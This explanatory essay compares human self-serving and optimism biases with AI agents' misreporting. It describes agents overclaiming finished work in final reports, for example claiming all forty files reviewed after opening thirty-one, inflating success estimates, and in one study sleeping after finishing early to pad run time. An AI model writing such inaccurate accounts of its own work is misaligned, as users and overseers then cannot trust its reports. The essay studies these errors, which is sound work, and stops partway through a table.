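# Self-serving bias and escalation of commitment in reports on one's own work, in people and in AI agents

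## What the biases are and how a report can be checked

People who report on their own work often err in their own favour. They may promise the work sooner than they can deliver it, stick to a failing plan, rate the result too highly, or blame circumstances when the work goes wrong. Psychologists have studied these errors since the 1970s, mostly under four names: self-serving bias, optimism bias, the planning fallacy and escalation of commitment. Language models now carry out long jobs and write reports on them, and researchers have begun to look for similar errors in those reports.

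Suppose an inspector has to test the forty fire extinguishers in an office building. He tests thirty-one, finds the remaining rooms locked, and signs a sheet marked "all forty tested". Or suppose an AI agent, a language model that can open files and run commands on a computer, has to review forty files of program code for security faults. It opens thirty-one, then reports that it reviewed all forty. A log of the doors or files opened would prove both statements false, but it is harder to find out why the inspector and the agent made them.

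### Four biases, and when they act

Self-serving bias is the tendency to credit oneself for success and blame external causes for failure. *Exploring Causes of the Self-serving Bias* (Shepperd, Malone and Sweeny, 2008) counts ability, effort and personal traits as internal causes, and luck, other people, the weather or the economy as external ones. In one of its examples, a worker credits a promotion to hard work but blames an unfair boss when refused one. The bias arises late in the work, when there is an outcome for the reporter to explain.

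Optimism bias is the tendency to expect better outcomes for oneself than the evidence supports, and it acts before there is any outcome. *What is unrealistic optimism?* (Jefferson, Bortolotti and Kuzmanovic, 2017) distinguishes two forms. In the comparative form, people think their prospects are better than those of similar people. In the absolute form, they think their prospects are better than an objective measure indicates, such as an actuarial table or the grade they eventually get. A person can show one form without the other. For example, a woman may think she is less likely than other women to get breast cancer and still put her risk higher than a risk calculator would.

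The bias is also much easier to show in a group than in one person. If 70 per cent of a population think themselves less likely to divorce than the typical member, some of them must be wrong, but nobody can say which ones without knowing each person's real risk. Similarly, a single missed forecast doesn't show that a person is biased, because someone who gives each job a 90 per cent chance of success should fail one time in ten.

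The planning fallacy is the narrower tendency to underestimate the time or cost of one's own task although similar past tasks overran. The paper *Backward planning* classes it as a form of optimistic bias, but unlike people with general optimism, those who show it can be realistic, even gloomy, about their past record while being too optimistic about the current task. *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994), which takes the term from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, describes academics who carry a stuffed briefcase home every Friday, fully intending to finish everything in it, although they know they didn't get past the first job or two on any previous weekend.

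Escalation of commitment means putting more resources into a failing course of action because one has already committed to it. For example, a programmer is escalating if she has worked for three weeks on a rewrite that keeps failing its tests and starts a fourth week mainly because of the first three. But persistence is not always a mistake. Staw (1981), in *The Escalation of Commitment To a Course of Action*, traces the cycle to the fact that people can often recoup a loss by committing more after a setback. A study of escalation therefore has to show that the earlier commitment changed the choice beyond what the prospects of success would explain.

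| Moment | What the reporter has to judge | Bias | What to compare the judgment with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | How will it go, and when will it be done? | Optimism bias, planning fallacy | The outcome, and the record of similar tasks |
| Persisting | Carry on or stop? | Escalation of commitment | The choice of someone with the same facts and no earlier stake |
| Rating | How good is it, and how much is finished? | Better-than-average effect | An independent grade, or a log of the work |
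| Explaining | Why did it turn out this way? | Self-serving bias | The same reporter's account of the opposite result |

The closest established term for the rating row, which none of the four names quite fits, is the better-than-average effect. Jefferson and colleagues describe it as people seeing themselves, their past behaviour and their lasting traits as better than they are. The inspector's sheet also belongs in that row because it is a claim about how much of the work is done.

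Bias at one moment can also add to bias at another, as when a convenient explanation of one failure helps to produce the next bad forecast. Buehler and colleagues imagine an academic who blames last weekend's unfinished work on a visit from the in-laws. The in-laws are away this weekend, so last weekend no longer seems relevant, and the academic can make a forecast as hopeful as the last one.

### What an agent leaves behind

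A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. It becomes an AI agent when other software lets it use tools to work on a task over many steps. The model writes a request to open a file or run a command. The software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's context, which is the text the model is working from. The model then writes its next request. A long job may take hundreds of these rounds.

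The transcript contains all of the agent's messages and tool calls, and the results that came back. The final report is the message in which the agent tells the user what it did and found, and a busy user may read only that.

Agents are unusually easy to check because the software around them can routinely keep a complete log of their work, which nobody does for a human inspector. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) uses this record to define overclaiming. An agent overclaims when its final report asserts an action, or a degree of completion, that its own record contradicts. Applying the definition doesn't require guessing the agent's intent or judging the quality of its work. An agent that opens 31 of 40 files and reports opening 31 has not overclaimed, even if it missed every fault in them. If it describes its findings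 without giving the number, it has not made a false statement either, and the paper counts this separately as an omission.

A transcript shows what text reached the model, but not how the model processed it. The context may include a whole file that has no effect on the review.

A model's training can also affect how it writes reports. Developers first train the model to predict a very large body of text. In post-training, the model produces answers and carries out tasks, and people, programs or other models score the results. This training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever scored highly, which could include making work look finished.

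Shepperd and colleagues describe two motives behind self-serving explanations in people: the wish to maintain a sense of self-worth and the wish to make a good impression on others. In a model, however, "motive" can mean only a tendency, learned in training, to produce a certain kind of output in a certain kind of situation. An experimenter can establish such a tendency by changing the situation and seeing the output change. For example, if an agent's reports become more favorable when the instructions mention a grader, it has a tendency of this kind, but that doesn't show whether it feels pride, fear or anything else.

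### Why a false report gets written

The simplest explanation is missing information. The inspector's floor plan may have shown only thirty-one extinguishers, and someone in the office may have typed "forty" on the form. The agent may have listed the folder with a command that cut off its output after thirty-one names. Each report would then match the information that the inspector or the agent had.

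Forecasts can go wrong in a similar way. Following Kahneman and Tversky, Buehler and colleagues distinguish singular information, about the task at hand, from distributional information, about how long similar tasks took. A forecaster needs both, and the plan supplies only the first. In the planning fallacy, however, the forecaster by definition knows about past overruns but doesn't use that information. Buehler and colleagues suggest several reasons: prediction turns attention to the future, past tasks can seem too different from this one to compare, and people explain away old failures.

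Another possibility is that a wish or a prior commitment has bent the reporter's belief. The inspector saw some of the extinguishers through glass doors, would like to go home, and has come to think that a look counts as a test. Shepperd and colleagues borrow an account of how this can happen from the psychologist Thomas Gilovich. Faced with a welcome conclusion, people ask "Can I believe this?", and adequate evidence will do. Faced with an unwelcome one, they ask "Must I believe this?", and hold out for evidence that leaves no choice. At no point does the person decide to be unfair, and the result feels like an objective judgment. (How much of self-serving explanation needs a motive at all is an old dispute among psychologists.)

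Some philosophers hold that overly optimistic statements express hopes rather than beliefs, so the speaker need not think they will come true. Jefferson and colleagues answer that people act on these statements as they act on beliefs, for example by going without health insurance or starting firms. This suggests a way to check reports of finished work, which is to see whether the reporter acts as if the work is finished. Someone who believes the job is done should not be quietly going back to parts of it.

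The remaining explanation is that the reporter knows the report is inaccurate and writes it to suit an audience. The inspector fills in the whole sheet because the manager wants it full. Buehler and colleagues suggest that promoters of large public works may likewise give deliberately low estimates to win political approval. The original 1957 estimates for the Sydney Opera House were a cost of 7 million dollars and an opening in early 1963. A scaled-down version opened in 1973 and cost 102 million dollars. These figures are equally consistent with planners deceiving themselves or deceiving the public.

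For an agent, the definition of "knows better" should not depend on having a mind. One workable definition is that the agent's context contains the fact that contradicts its report, and the model states that fact correctly when asked in another way. For example, an agent meets both conditions if it reports reviewing all forty files but answers "thirty-one" when asked how many it opened.

### Observations that would separate the explanations

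If a report is wrong because information is missing, supplying that information should correct it. An experimenter can also vary whether the new information is welcome, as in a procedure by Tali Sharot, Christoph Korn and Ray Dolan that Jefferson and colleagues describe. People estimate their own risk of some misfortune, learn how common it is, and then estimate their risk again. People who were merely uninformed should change their estimates about as much after bad news as after equally surprising good news. A larger change after good news suggests that their beliefs are biased toward what they want to be true.

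With this procedure, an experimenter can mistake bad news for good. A man might put his own risk of a heart attack at 35 per cent, because of his family history, and the general rate at 25 per cent. If he learns that the true general rate is 30 per cent, an experimenter who compares that figure only with his estimate of his own risk would count it as good news. But it is bad news for him, because heart attacks are more common than he thought. Experimenters can avoid this mistake by first asking people to estimate the general rate.

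Comparing private and public reports helps to show whether an audience affects what people say. Greenberg, Pyszczynski and Solomon, in *The self-serving attributional bias*, gave people a test that mattered to their self-image, arranged for some to do well and others badly, and made the performance and the explanations either public or private. If people slant their explanations only to impress others, the slant should disappear in private, so a slant that remains must have another cause. An audience can also make a report more modest because, as Shepperd and colleagues point out, someone who claims too much looks like a braggart. A difference in either direction therefore suggests that the audience matters. *Distinguishing Intrapsychic From Interpersonal Motives in Psychological Theory and Research* warns that psychologists sometimes confuse motives to maintain a state of mind with motives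 to get something from other people. A study with only public reports is open to this confusion.

A private condition is hard to create for models because everything a model writes has some reader, and training may have shaped how it writes for all of them. Researchers can still change who the reader appears to be, or ask the question in a new conversation where no report depends on the answer.

A cleaner way to test ratings for bias is to change only the stated author of the work. People who grade their own essay have a stake in it, but they also know things about it that a stranger does not, so a higher grade might be partly earned. Removing the name does not help much, because people recognise what they wrote. A model in a new conversation usually has no record of the earlier one, so an experimenter can present identical text once as the model's own work and once as someone else's. Any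 consistent difference between the two ratings comes from the label.

### Scoring a reporter's confidence

When a reporter attaches probabilities to its work, arithmetic can replace some of the argument. Suppose an agent states its chance of success before each of ten tasks, with these invented results:

| Stated chance | Tasks | Successes | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 | 3 | 75% |
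| 80% | 4 | 1 | 25% |
| 60% | 2 | 0 | 0% |

The overconfidence gap is the average predicted chance of success minus the actual success rate, in percentage points. The average prediction here is (4 × 90 + 4 × 80 + 2 × 60) / 10, which is 80 per cent. Four of the ten tasks succeeded, so the rate is 40 per cent and the gap is 40 points. A negative gap would mean the agent did better than it predicted.

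Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events happen. The two have to match at each level of confidence, so a small overall gap is not enough. For example, about nine in ten of the tasks rated at 90 per cent should succeed. The agent in the table is overconfident in every row.

Discrimination is how well the ratings separate good work from bad, regardless of how high or low they are overall. A common measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen success got a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure, with a tie counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

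The ten tasks include four successes and six failures, which make 24 success-failure pairs. Each of the three successes rated at 90 per cent ties with one failure and beats the other five, scoring 5.5 points, or 16.5 for all three. The success rated at 80 per cent loses to the failure rated at 90, ties with three others and beats the last two, scoring 3.5. The total is 20 out of 24, an AUROC of about 0.83.

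This agent is badly overconfident but still quite good at telling which tasks will work. An agent that gave every task a 40 per cent chance would have the opposite problem. It would have a gap of zero and perfect calibration on these ten tasks, but all 24 pairs would be ties, so its AUROC would be 0.5 and its forecasts wouldn't help anyone decide which results to double-check.

Taking 40 points off each of the first agent's forecasts would remove the gap and leave the AUROC at 0.83. It would not fix the calibration. The forecasts would now be 50, 40 and 20 per cent against actual rates of 75, 25 and 0, too low on the first row and too high on the other two, with the errors cancelling in the average. (Ten tasks are also far too few for a real study, since a single different result would move the success rate by ten points.)

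These measures provide evidence about the three explanations but cannot show which is correct. An AUROC near 0.5 suggests that the reporter lacks, or fails to use, the information that would distinguish one task from another. A high AUROC with a large gap means that the reporter can rank the tasks but gets the overall level wrong. This could happen because the reporter has never seen the overall success rate, or because the reporter knows it and deliberately inflates the estimates given to the reader.

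## Students who misjudged when they would finish, and models that misjudge their own running time

Buehler and colleagues phoned 37 psychology students who were working on their theses in the last semester of an honours course at the University of Waterloo in Canada. They asked each student to predict as accurately as possible when they would finish, then to say when they would finish if everything went as well as possible and if everything went as badly as possible. The course coordinator later recorded when each student submitted their thesis.

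| Prediction | Average days predicted | Average days taken | Students who finished by that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best case | 27.4 | 55.5 | 10.8% |
| Best guess | 33.9 | 55.5 | 29.7% |
| Worst case | 48.6 | 55.5 | 48.7% |

The students' best guesses of when they would finish their theses were about three weeks too early on average, and fewer than half finished even by their worst-case date. The true average delay was longer, because the averages leave out four students who hadn't handed in a thesis two semesters later.

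Although the students misjudged how many days they would need, those who expected to take longer generally did. The correlation between predicted and actual days was 0.77, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

A second study makes this pattern hard to explain without bias. In it, 104 students each named a school project and a private one that they meant to finish within a week, gave a date for each, and said how certain they were of meeting it. For school projects they were 74.1 per cent certain on average but met the date 37.1 per cent of the time, an overconfidence gap of 37 points. For private projects, such as fixing a bicycle or cleaning an apartment, the figures were 69.9 and 42.5 per cent, a gap of 27 points. Unbiased students who named the single most likely date would still finish late more often than early, because a thesis can easily run two months late but can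 hardly finish two months early. But if they knew that their date was only the most likely of many, they wouldn't be three-quarters sure of meeting it.

The students might also have named early dates to impress the researchers. To check, the experimenters told some of them that the study would compare predicted with actual times, and told the others only that it concerned student activities. Anyone giving a date for show should have been more careful in the first group, but the two groups were equally optimistic. (This study relied on the students' own word for when they finished. The thesis study did not.)

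Missing a forecast often had little consequence for these students. Sixty-two of them had an outside deadline for the school project. On average, the deadline was 12.9 days away, and they predicted that they would finish in 5.9 days but took 11.0. Four in five still met the deadline.

### What the students thought about while predicting

In the third study, 78 students spoke their thoughts into a tape recorder while they predicted when they would finish a school project. About 71 per cent of the thoughts were plans for doing the work, such as which morning was free and whose computer to borrow. Only 3 per cent were about possible problems, and 7 per cent were about past experience, mostly successes. Yet when the researchers asked afterwards, nearly all of the students could remember a late project.

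If people make this error because they neglect the past, making them consider it should correct the error. The fourth study tested this with 123 students and a computer tutorial that took about an hour and was due within one or two weeks. The computer recorded when each student finished. One group predicted without any prompting. A second group first described how far ahead of the deadline they usually finished similar work, and was told to keep that in mind. A third group did the same, then worked out the date they would finish if they followed their usual habit, and wrote a plausible story of how that could happen.

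| Group | Days predicted | Days taken | Finished by predicted time | Average size of error, in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prompting | 5.5 | 6.8 | 29.3% | 1.8 |
| Recalled past work | 5.3 | 6.3 | 38.1% | 2.0 |
| Recalled it and connected it to this task | 7.0 | 7.0 | 60.0% | 1.9 |

Remembering past finishing times did almost nothing to reduce the bias by itself. Students wrote down that they usually finish about a day before the deadline, then predicted that this time they would finish several days before it. Connecting the record to the task removed the average bias, but only because some students had become too pessimistic and offset those who were still too optimistic. The typical error (last column) was as large as before. It's also unclear whether memory caused the improvement in the average, because the third group had to imagine finishing later than planned. Picturing a bad outcome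 can reduce overconfidence by itself, which is the idea behind premortems.

In the fifth study, 123 new participants each predicted when one of the students in the unprompted group would finish. They knew the student's own prediction and the deadline. Some also saw the student's thoughts about the task, some the student's past record, and some both. On average, these observers predicted 8.5 days, while the students had predicted 5.5 and took 6.8. Nearly half of the observers mentioned the student's past, compared with 2.4 per cent of the students. However, observers who saw the student's hopeful plans but not the past record still predicted 8.0 days, so access to the record explains only a small part of the difference between the observers' and students' predictions. The observers were no more accurate than the students, because they overestimated how long the task would take.

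Students also explained their lateness in ways that made it seem unlikely to recur. In the tutorial study, those who finished late gave more temporary and more specific reasons than those who finished on time. They did not blame other people or circumstances significantly more, although self-serving bias would predict that they would. Buehler and colleagues acknowledge that the difference in reasons may not reflect bias, because people with unsettled lives may really be late for one-off reasons.

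### One forecast, made two ways

Kahneman and Tversky's two kinds of information correspond to two ways of forecasting. The inside view starts from the plan for the job at hand, and the outside view starts from the record of similar jobs. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Dan Lovallo blame overly optimistic forecasts on the inside view, because it ties the prediction to a plan.

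Suppose a student in the next year's thesis course wants to predict when she will finish. She has 12 days of statistics left, 14 days of writing and 8 days of revisions. On the inside view, she adds these up and gets 34 days. On the outside view, she uses last year's students, who took 55.5 days on average from a similar point, and forecasts about 56 days. Four of last year's 37 students had still not finished after two semesters, so she should also allow for a roughly one in nine chance of taking much longer.

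Her plan is still useful, because last year's students who predicted shorter times tended to finish sooner. Suppose a friend's plan lists 20 days of work, which is 13.9 days less than last year's average prediction of 33.9. If predicted and actual times were equally spread out, the correlation of 0.77 means that he should expect to beat last year's average actual time of 55.5 days by about 77 per cent of that difference. His forecast is then 55.5 − 0.77 × 13.9, or about 45 days, which is more than twice his plan but still well below the average.

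The best-known example comes from Kahneman's own work, and *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote* and *Major projects* (2013) both quote his account of it. In 1976 he was on a team writing a school curriculum on judgment and decision-making in Israel. After about a year, he asked everyone to write down how many months it would take to reach a complete draft. He then asked a colleague who knew about curriculum projects to think of comparable teams. The colleague said that about 40 per cent of them had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He rated this team slightly below average. He had known all this from the beginning but had not used it in his own estimate. According to LitCharts' *Part 3, Chapter 23*, a study guide to Kahneman's later book, the team carried on, the project took eight years, and nobody ever used the textbook.

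Reference class forecasting turns the outside view into a procedure. A planner picks a set of finished projects similar to the proposed one, finds out how far each overran, and bases the new estimate on that record. In the simplest version, the planner uses the class's average result, unadjusted, as the forecast. *The outside view* lists the Edinburgh Tram and London's Crossrail railway among the projects whose planners have used the method.

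The spread of past results is often more useful than the average, because it lets planners choose how much risk to accept and see what budget that requires. Suppose ten comparable tram lines overran their budgets by 0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 30, 40, 50, 70 and 120 per cent (invented figures). A city with a plan costed at 100 million could add the average overrun and budget 136 million. If it wanted a budget that would have been enough for eight of the ten lines, it would need 150 million.

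Predictions based on past work depend on choosing the right past tasks for comparison, and a reasonable choice can still fail, as it did for the tutorial students. They had finished similar assignments about 1.3 days before the deadline. Subtracting 1.3 days from each new deadline gives a prediction of 5.7 days for the one-week group and 12.7 for the two-week group, but they took 4.3 and 9.1 days. Buehler and colleagues concluded that they had no compelling evidence that people can use memories of past work to make more accurate time estimates.

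### Optimism or salesmanship

A low estimate can win approval for the builder of a large project, which raises a suspicion of dishonesty that a student thesis doesn't. *Planning for the planning fallacy* gives a cognitive explanation for overruns. It cites Wembley Stadium, Windows Vista and Boeing's 787 as prominent examples, says that such cases are not abnormal, and follows Kahneman and Lovallo in attributing them to the inside view. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, and two colleagues argued in 2002 that strategic misrepresentation, or lying, better explains overruns in transport projects. They reasoned that honest mistakes should fall on both sides of the true cost and shrink as planners gain experience, but cost estimates for public works are mostly too low, and decades of experience haven't corrected them.

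Both accounts predict one-sided errors that persist for decades. Such errors count against random error, but the planning fallacy isn't random error. The Waterloo students had no budget to win, yet their predictions were wrong mainly in one direction, and they were still wrong immediately after the students wrote down their own record.

A third possible explanation for overruns is the way projects are selected, which can produce them without wishful thinking or lies. Suppose five proposed tunnels would each cost 100 million, and the honest estimates are 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120 million. The estimates are right on average, but a government that builds the tunnel with the lowest estimate will overrun by 25 per cent. Records of finished projects include only those that someone chose to build, so they can show a bias that the estimators didn't have.

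Comparing the planners' official forecasts with their private ones, or with estimates for the same project from people who gain nothing if it goes ahead, would help tell these accounts apart. A gap between private and official figures would point to salesmanship. The remedy also depends on which account is right. Reference class forecasting can help a planner who is honestly too hopeful, but if a promoter wants a low number, someone else has to choose the reference class, because the promoter can pick a flattering one.

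### How much of optimism bias is arithmetic?

Nobody in that argument disputes that the estimates are too low. By contrast, critics of the research on optimism about life in general have questioned whether some of the standard evidence shows any bias.

In a classic 1980 study, the psychologist Neil Weinstein asked college students how their chances of various good and bad events compared with their classmates'. On average, the students thought they were more likely than their classmates to experience the good events and less likely to experience the bad ones.

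Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn objected in 2011 that people with no bias could give the same answers. If an illness will strike 5 people in 100, and all 100 know whether they will get it, the 95 who won't might rate their risk −1 on a scale from −3 (much less likely than average) to +3 (much more likely). The other five would answer +3. The group average is then (−95 + 15) / 100, or −0.8, which looks like optimism although nobody has made a mistake. In true probabilities the differences cancel, because 95 people are 5 percentage points below the average risk and five people are 95 points above it. The rating scale stops at +3, so the five high ratings can't offset the 95 low ones.

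This also limits the argument that if 70 per cent of people think they are less likely to divorce than the typical person, some must be wrong. The argument holds if "typical" means the median person, but not if it means the average, because a few high-risk people can pull the average above most people's risk. Rare good events offer a way to test this objection. Few people win a major scholarship, so most would be correct to rate their chances below average, and the group would look pessimistic. If people are really optimistic, the group should look optimistic about both good and bad events.

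Belief-updating studies measure how far people change their estimates after good and bad news, so they need no comparison with classmates. Punit Shah and colleagues, including Harris and Hahn, argued in 2016 that these studies have statistical faults of their own. One is that equally surprising news doesn't always justify equal changes. A smoker who puts his risk of some disease at one and a half times the general rate should lower his estimate by 15 points when he learns that the rate is 10 points lower than he thought. A non-smoker who puts her risk at half the general rate should raise her estimate by only 5 points when the rate turns out to be 10 points higher. If people like the smoker get more of the good news, unbiased people will appear to be biased toward good news. Neil Garrett and Tali Sharot replied in 2017 with analyses that tried to correct for such problems, and they still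 found larger changes after good news. The effect may well be real, but its size depends heavily on the method of analysis.

The thesis study provides stronger evidence because it compares the date each student predicted with the day the student submitted the thesis. It doesn't rely on students rating themselves against classmates or on assumptions about how people should react to news.

### Models and the clock

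Language models' time estimates can be checked in the same way, by timing the work. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, asked four models how many seconds they would need for each of 68 tasks, such as writing a short program, summarising a document or composing a haiku, then timed the models as they did them. Two of the models, GPT-5 and the older GPT-4o, are OpenAI products. The other two, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-8B, are small open models that ran on the researcher's own hardware.

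| Model | Median of estimated time divided by actual time | Correlation between estimated and actual time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.11 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | 3.60 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| OLMo3-7B | 0.55 | −0.06 |

Only the OpenAI models overestimated task times by the factor of 4 to 7 given in the paper's summary. The typical estimate from each of the two open models was too short, and neither model's estimates were significantly related to how long the tasks took.

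Garikaparthi also asked the models which of two tasks would take longer. On eleven pairs chosen because the task with the harder label was quicker, GPT-5 was right only twice. This suggests that it bases its answers on how difficult a task sounds. I wouldn't rely on this result much, though, because the other three models scored close to chance on the same pairs, and in several pairs the two times differed by less than a second.

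Results were mixed on six longer jobs, in which the models used tools to build a web page or debug a project. GPT-5 finished each job in 41 to 75 seconds but had predicted it would take 6 to 26 times as long. GPT-4o took about ten minutes each on four of the six jobs. Its predictions for those four ranged from 0.4 to 2 times the actual time, and three were too short.

A larger test with newer systems, *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026), appeared in October. It used 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks, ranging from science questions to research jobs that can last for days. The three agents tested were Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, each working in its maker's coding software. In one session, the agent estimated how many minutes a task would take. In a separate session, it did the task with no time limit while a timer it could not access measured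 the run.

| | Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median forecast | 15 min | 15 min | 15 min |
| Median running time | 13 min | 10 min | 6 min |
| Forecasts that were too high | 63% | 66% | 83% |
| Average overestimate | 1.3 times | 1.4 times | about 3 times |
| Typical miss in either direction | 2.6 times | 2.9 times | 3.8 times |

The last two rows differ because overestimates and underestimates cancel out in the average overestimate but not in the typical miss. If an agent forecasts twice the true time for one task and half the true time for the next, its average overestimate is zero, but its typical miss is a factor of 2. Fable and Astra mostly follow this pattern, with forecasts that vary widely but are only slightly too long on average. Sol has a consistent bias. All three forecast longer times for longer tasks. When one task takes ten times as long as another,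 Fable's and Sol's forecasts are about 8 times as long, and Astra's are about 13 times as long.

Both papers contrast human and machine timing, and Ofengenden and Andriushchenko describe their agents as erring in the opposite direction from people. That is true of most of these models, but the students and the agents were forecasting different things. The Waterloo tutorial took about an hour of work, and students finished it nearly a week after receiving it, so they mostly misjudged when they would get round to it. An agent starts at once and has no other commitments, so it forecasts only working time. The definition of a planning fallacy also requires ignoring past overruns, and an agent has no memory of any, so its error isn't a planning fallacy in either direction.

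### Do models repeat human durations?

The models' forecasts may be long because the models learned from human writing how long tasks take people, and repeat those figures when predicting their own times. Garikaparthi favours a version of this explanation, in which the models have information about human durations but no access to their own speed.

Fable 5 and Sol do not simply repeat human figures when they estimate their own running time, because their estimates depend on who will do the work. In an earlier experiment, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko changed only the worker named in the question, over 4,100 fresh sessions. Fable's estimates for a skilled human professional were about four times as long as those for itself, and Sol's were about three times as long. Replacing "complete" with "finish" changed the estimates by only about a tenth, so the effect of changing the worker is much larger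 than the noise from wording. For rebuilding LuaJIT, a fast implementation of a programming language, Fable estimated 480 minutes (8 hours) for itself and 240,000 minutes (4,000 hours) for a human.

So the simple version is wrong for large jobs. It may still hold for small ones, since neither model expected to be faster than a person on short tasks. That would fit the large overestimates on Garikaparthi's single-response tasks, which were all short.

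Another early experiment suggests that agents' time estimates may reflect neither how long a person would take nor how long the agent itself will take. Two older agents, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, had to rebuild programs without seeing the original code, which can take a person hours or days. Both usually guessed around an hour and a half. Opus looked well calibrated because it took 85 minutes on average, while GPT-5.5 took 17.5 minutes and looked badly overcautious. But their forecasts barely changed with the length of the task, so Opus was right on average mostly because it happened to work slowly enough to match its usual guess.

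That would also explain the results for the open models in Garikaparthi's study. If an estimate depends mainly on the task description, whether it is too long or too short depends on how fast the model runs. Making GPT-5 reason longer before answering brought its running time closer to its estimates, and the median estimate fell from 7.8 times the actual time to 3.8. Garikaparthi concludes from a similar test on Qwen that its estimates ignore the extra reasoning, but the numbers don't quite support this. The reasoning mode made Qwen's output 3 to 5 times longer. If running time rose in proportion and the estimates stayed the same, the median ratio of estimated to actual time should have fallen from 0.78 to around 0.2. It fell only to 0.59, so the estimates must have grown too, though by less than the running time.

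Some of this error would remain however careful the model was. Garikaparthi points out that providers sell the same model at different speeds, and the prompt doesn't indicate which speed is in use. The same forecast can't be right for both. In the terms used for the inspector and his floor plan, the model is missing information, whereas the Waterloo students had the information and set it aside.

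Supplying the information should then help, and some evidence suggests it does. After GPT-5 was told how far off it had been on one task, its average overestimate fell from 13.2 times to 2.3 times. The test used only five tasks before the feedback and five different ones after it, so the change of tasks may explain some of the improvement.

Asking agents afterwards how long they took gives better evidence. On 23 finished tasks, Sol's answers were typically within 7 per cent of the true time when it could see the full session. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko removed the timestamps and other time cues from the transcript, Sol's answers were typically off by a factor of 5.4, and Fable's and Astra's by a factor of about 2.6. In Garikaparthi's study, GPT-4o had no such cues and reported 30 seconds for jobs that had run for ten minutes.

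Being able to check the time doesn't ensure that an agent keeps to a schedule. When three models with access to a clock were told to work for a set amount of time, Astra ended 63 per cent of its runs within 5 per cent of the requested time, Sol 39 per cent and Fable 4 per cent. In 14 of the 158 Astra runs with readable transcripts, the model appeared to finish the task early and then ran a command to sleep until the time was up.

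## Coding agents asked how likely they were to succeed

Agents mostly overestimate how long a task will take them, but when asked whether they will succeed, they are usually too optimistic. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested agents' estimates of success on 100 tasks chosen at random from SWE-bench Pro, a programming benchmark. The benchmark's tasks involve repairing or extending an existing program, and a typical solution changes about 107 lines in four files. Automated tests check whether the agent's patch (its set of changes) works.

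The study used OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. For each model, one agent attempted the task, and a second agent running the same model estimated the first agent's chance of success. The second agent could read the code but not run or change it. Before the work, it had only the code and the task description. During the work, it also had a record of the first agent's steps so far. Afterwards, it had the finished patch.

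| Average estimate | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Halfway | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| **Actual success rate** | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| **Overconfidence gap after the work** | 38 points | 55 points | 34 points |

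The errors also leaned toward overconfidence. Across all the models and ways of asking, the agents gave a 70 per cent or higher chance of success in 62 per cent of their estimates for failed attempts, but a chance below 30 per cent in only 11 per cent of their estimates for successful ones.

The inflated estimates were barely higher for good patches than for bad ones, so they were of little use even for ranking patches. After the work, the AUROC was 0.58 for GPT, 0.51 for Gemini and 0.55 for Claude, where 0.5 is chance. Estimates made before the work did slightly better, at 0.62, 0.53 and 0.64, although the later judge had the same task description and could also see the patch. The difference may be luck. For GPT, the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and from 0.46 to 0.70 after it, so the later estimates may have been no better than chance.

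If the difference is real, it may arise because a plausible patch draws the judge's attention away from what makes the task hard. Kaddour and colleagues illustrate this with a task to add a dark-mode setting to the web browser qutebrowser. Before the work, the judge gave a 45 per cent chance of success and named the main risk, that the agent would need the exact name of a setting inside Chromium and had no reference to look it up in. After seeing the patch, the judge said that the logic seemed sound and gave 82 per cent, but the patch failed. One example can't establish the explanation, but there is some further support for it, because telling the judge to look for bugs improved discrimination for two of the three models.

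The overall level of the estimates is easier to correct than their ranking of patches. When Kaddour and colleagues used the known outcomes to rescale the estimates GPT gave after the work, its calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.01. Calibration error is the average distance between the stated chance of success and the actual success rate, taken over groups of similar estimates. But the original estimates hardly separated good patches from bad, so the rescaled ones give little information beyond the overall success rate of about a third.

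### Confidence during the work

Confidence fell as the work went on in 71 per cent of GPT's runs and 97 per cent of Claude's. These drops would give a user little help in deciding which runs to stop early, because average confidence in the runs that later succeeded stayed within 5 points of average confidence in the runs that failed. Claude's confidence fell further in successful runs, by 46 points against 38 in failed ones. Gemini's confidence distinguished successful runs from failed ones better, with an AUROC that rose from 0.49 at the first checkpoint to 0.64 at the second and third.

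Claude's average estimate then jumped from 17 per cent at the last checkpoint to 61 per cent for the finished patch. Separate judges with different evidence made the two estimates, so the jump doesn't show one agent becoming more confident. Perhaps a complete patch looks better than half-done work, whether or not the patch is right.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found a different pattern when they questioned the working agent itself. After every tool call, they asked it how likely it was to eventually solve its task, which came from an older benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. All ten models were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. Doing the work may make an agent more hopeful than reading about it does, but the two studies also used different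 models, tasks and prompts. A proper test would put both questions to the same model about the same runs.

### Rating another model's patches

If self-serving bias caused the overconfidence, a model should overrate its own patches and judge another model's more accurately. Kaddour and colleagues tested this on a sample of 25.

| Judge | Average estimate for GPT's patches | Average estimate for Gemini's patches |
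|---|---|---|
| GPT | 74% | 51% |
| Gemini | 91% | 72% |

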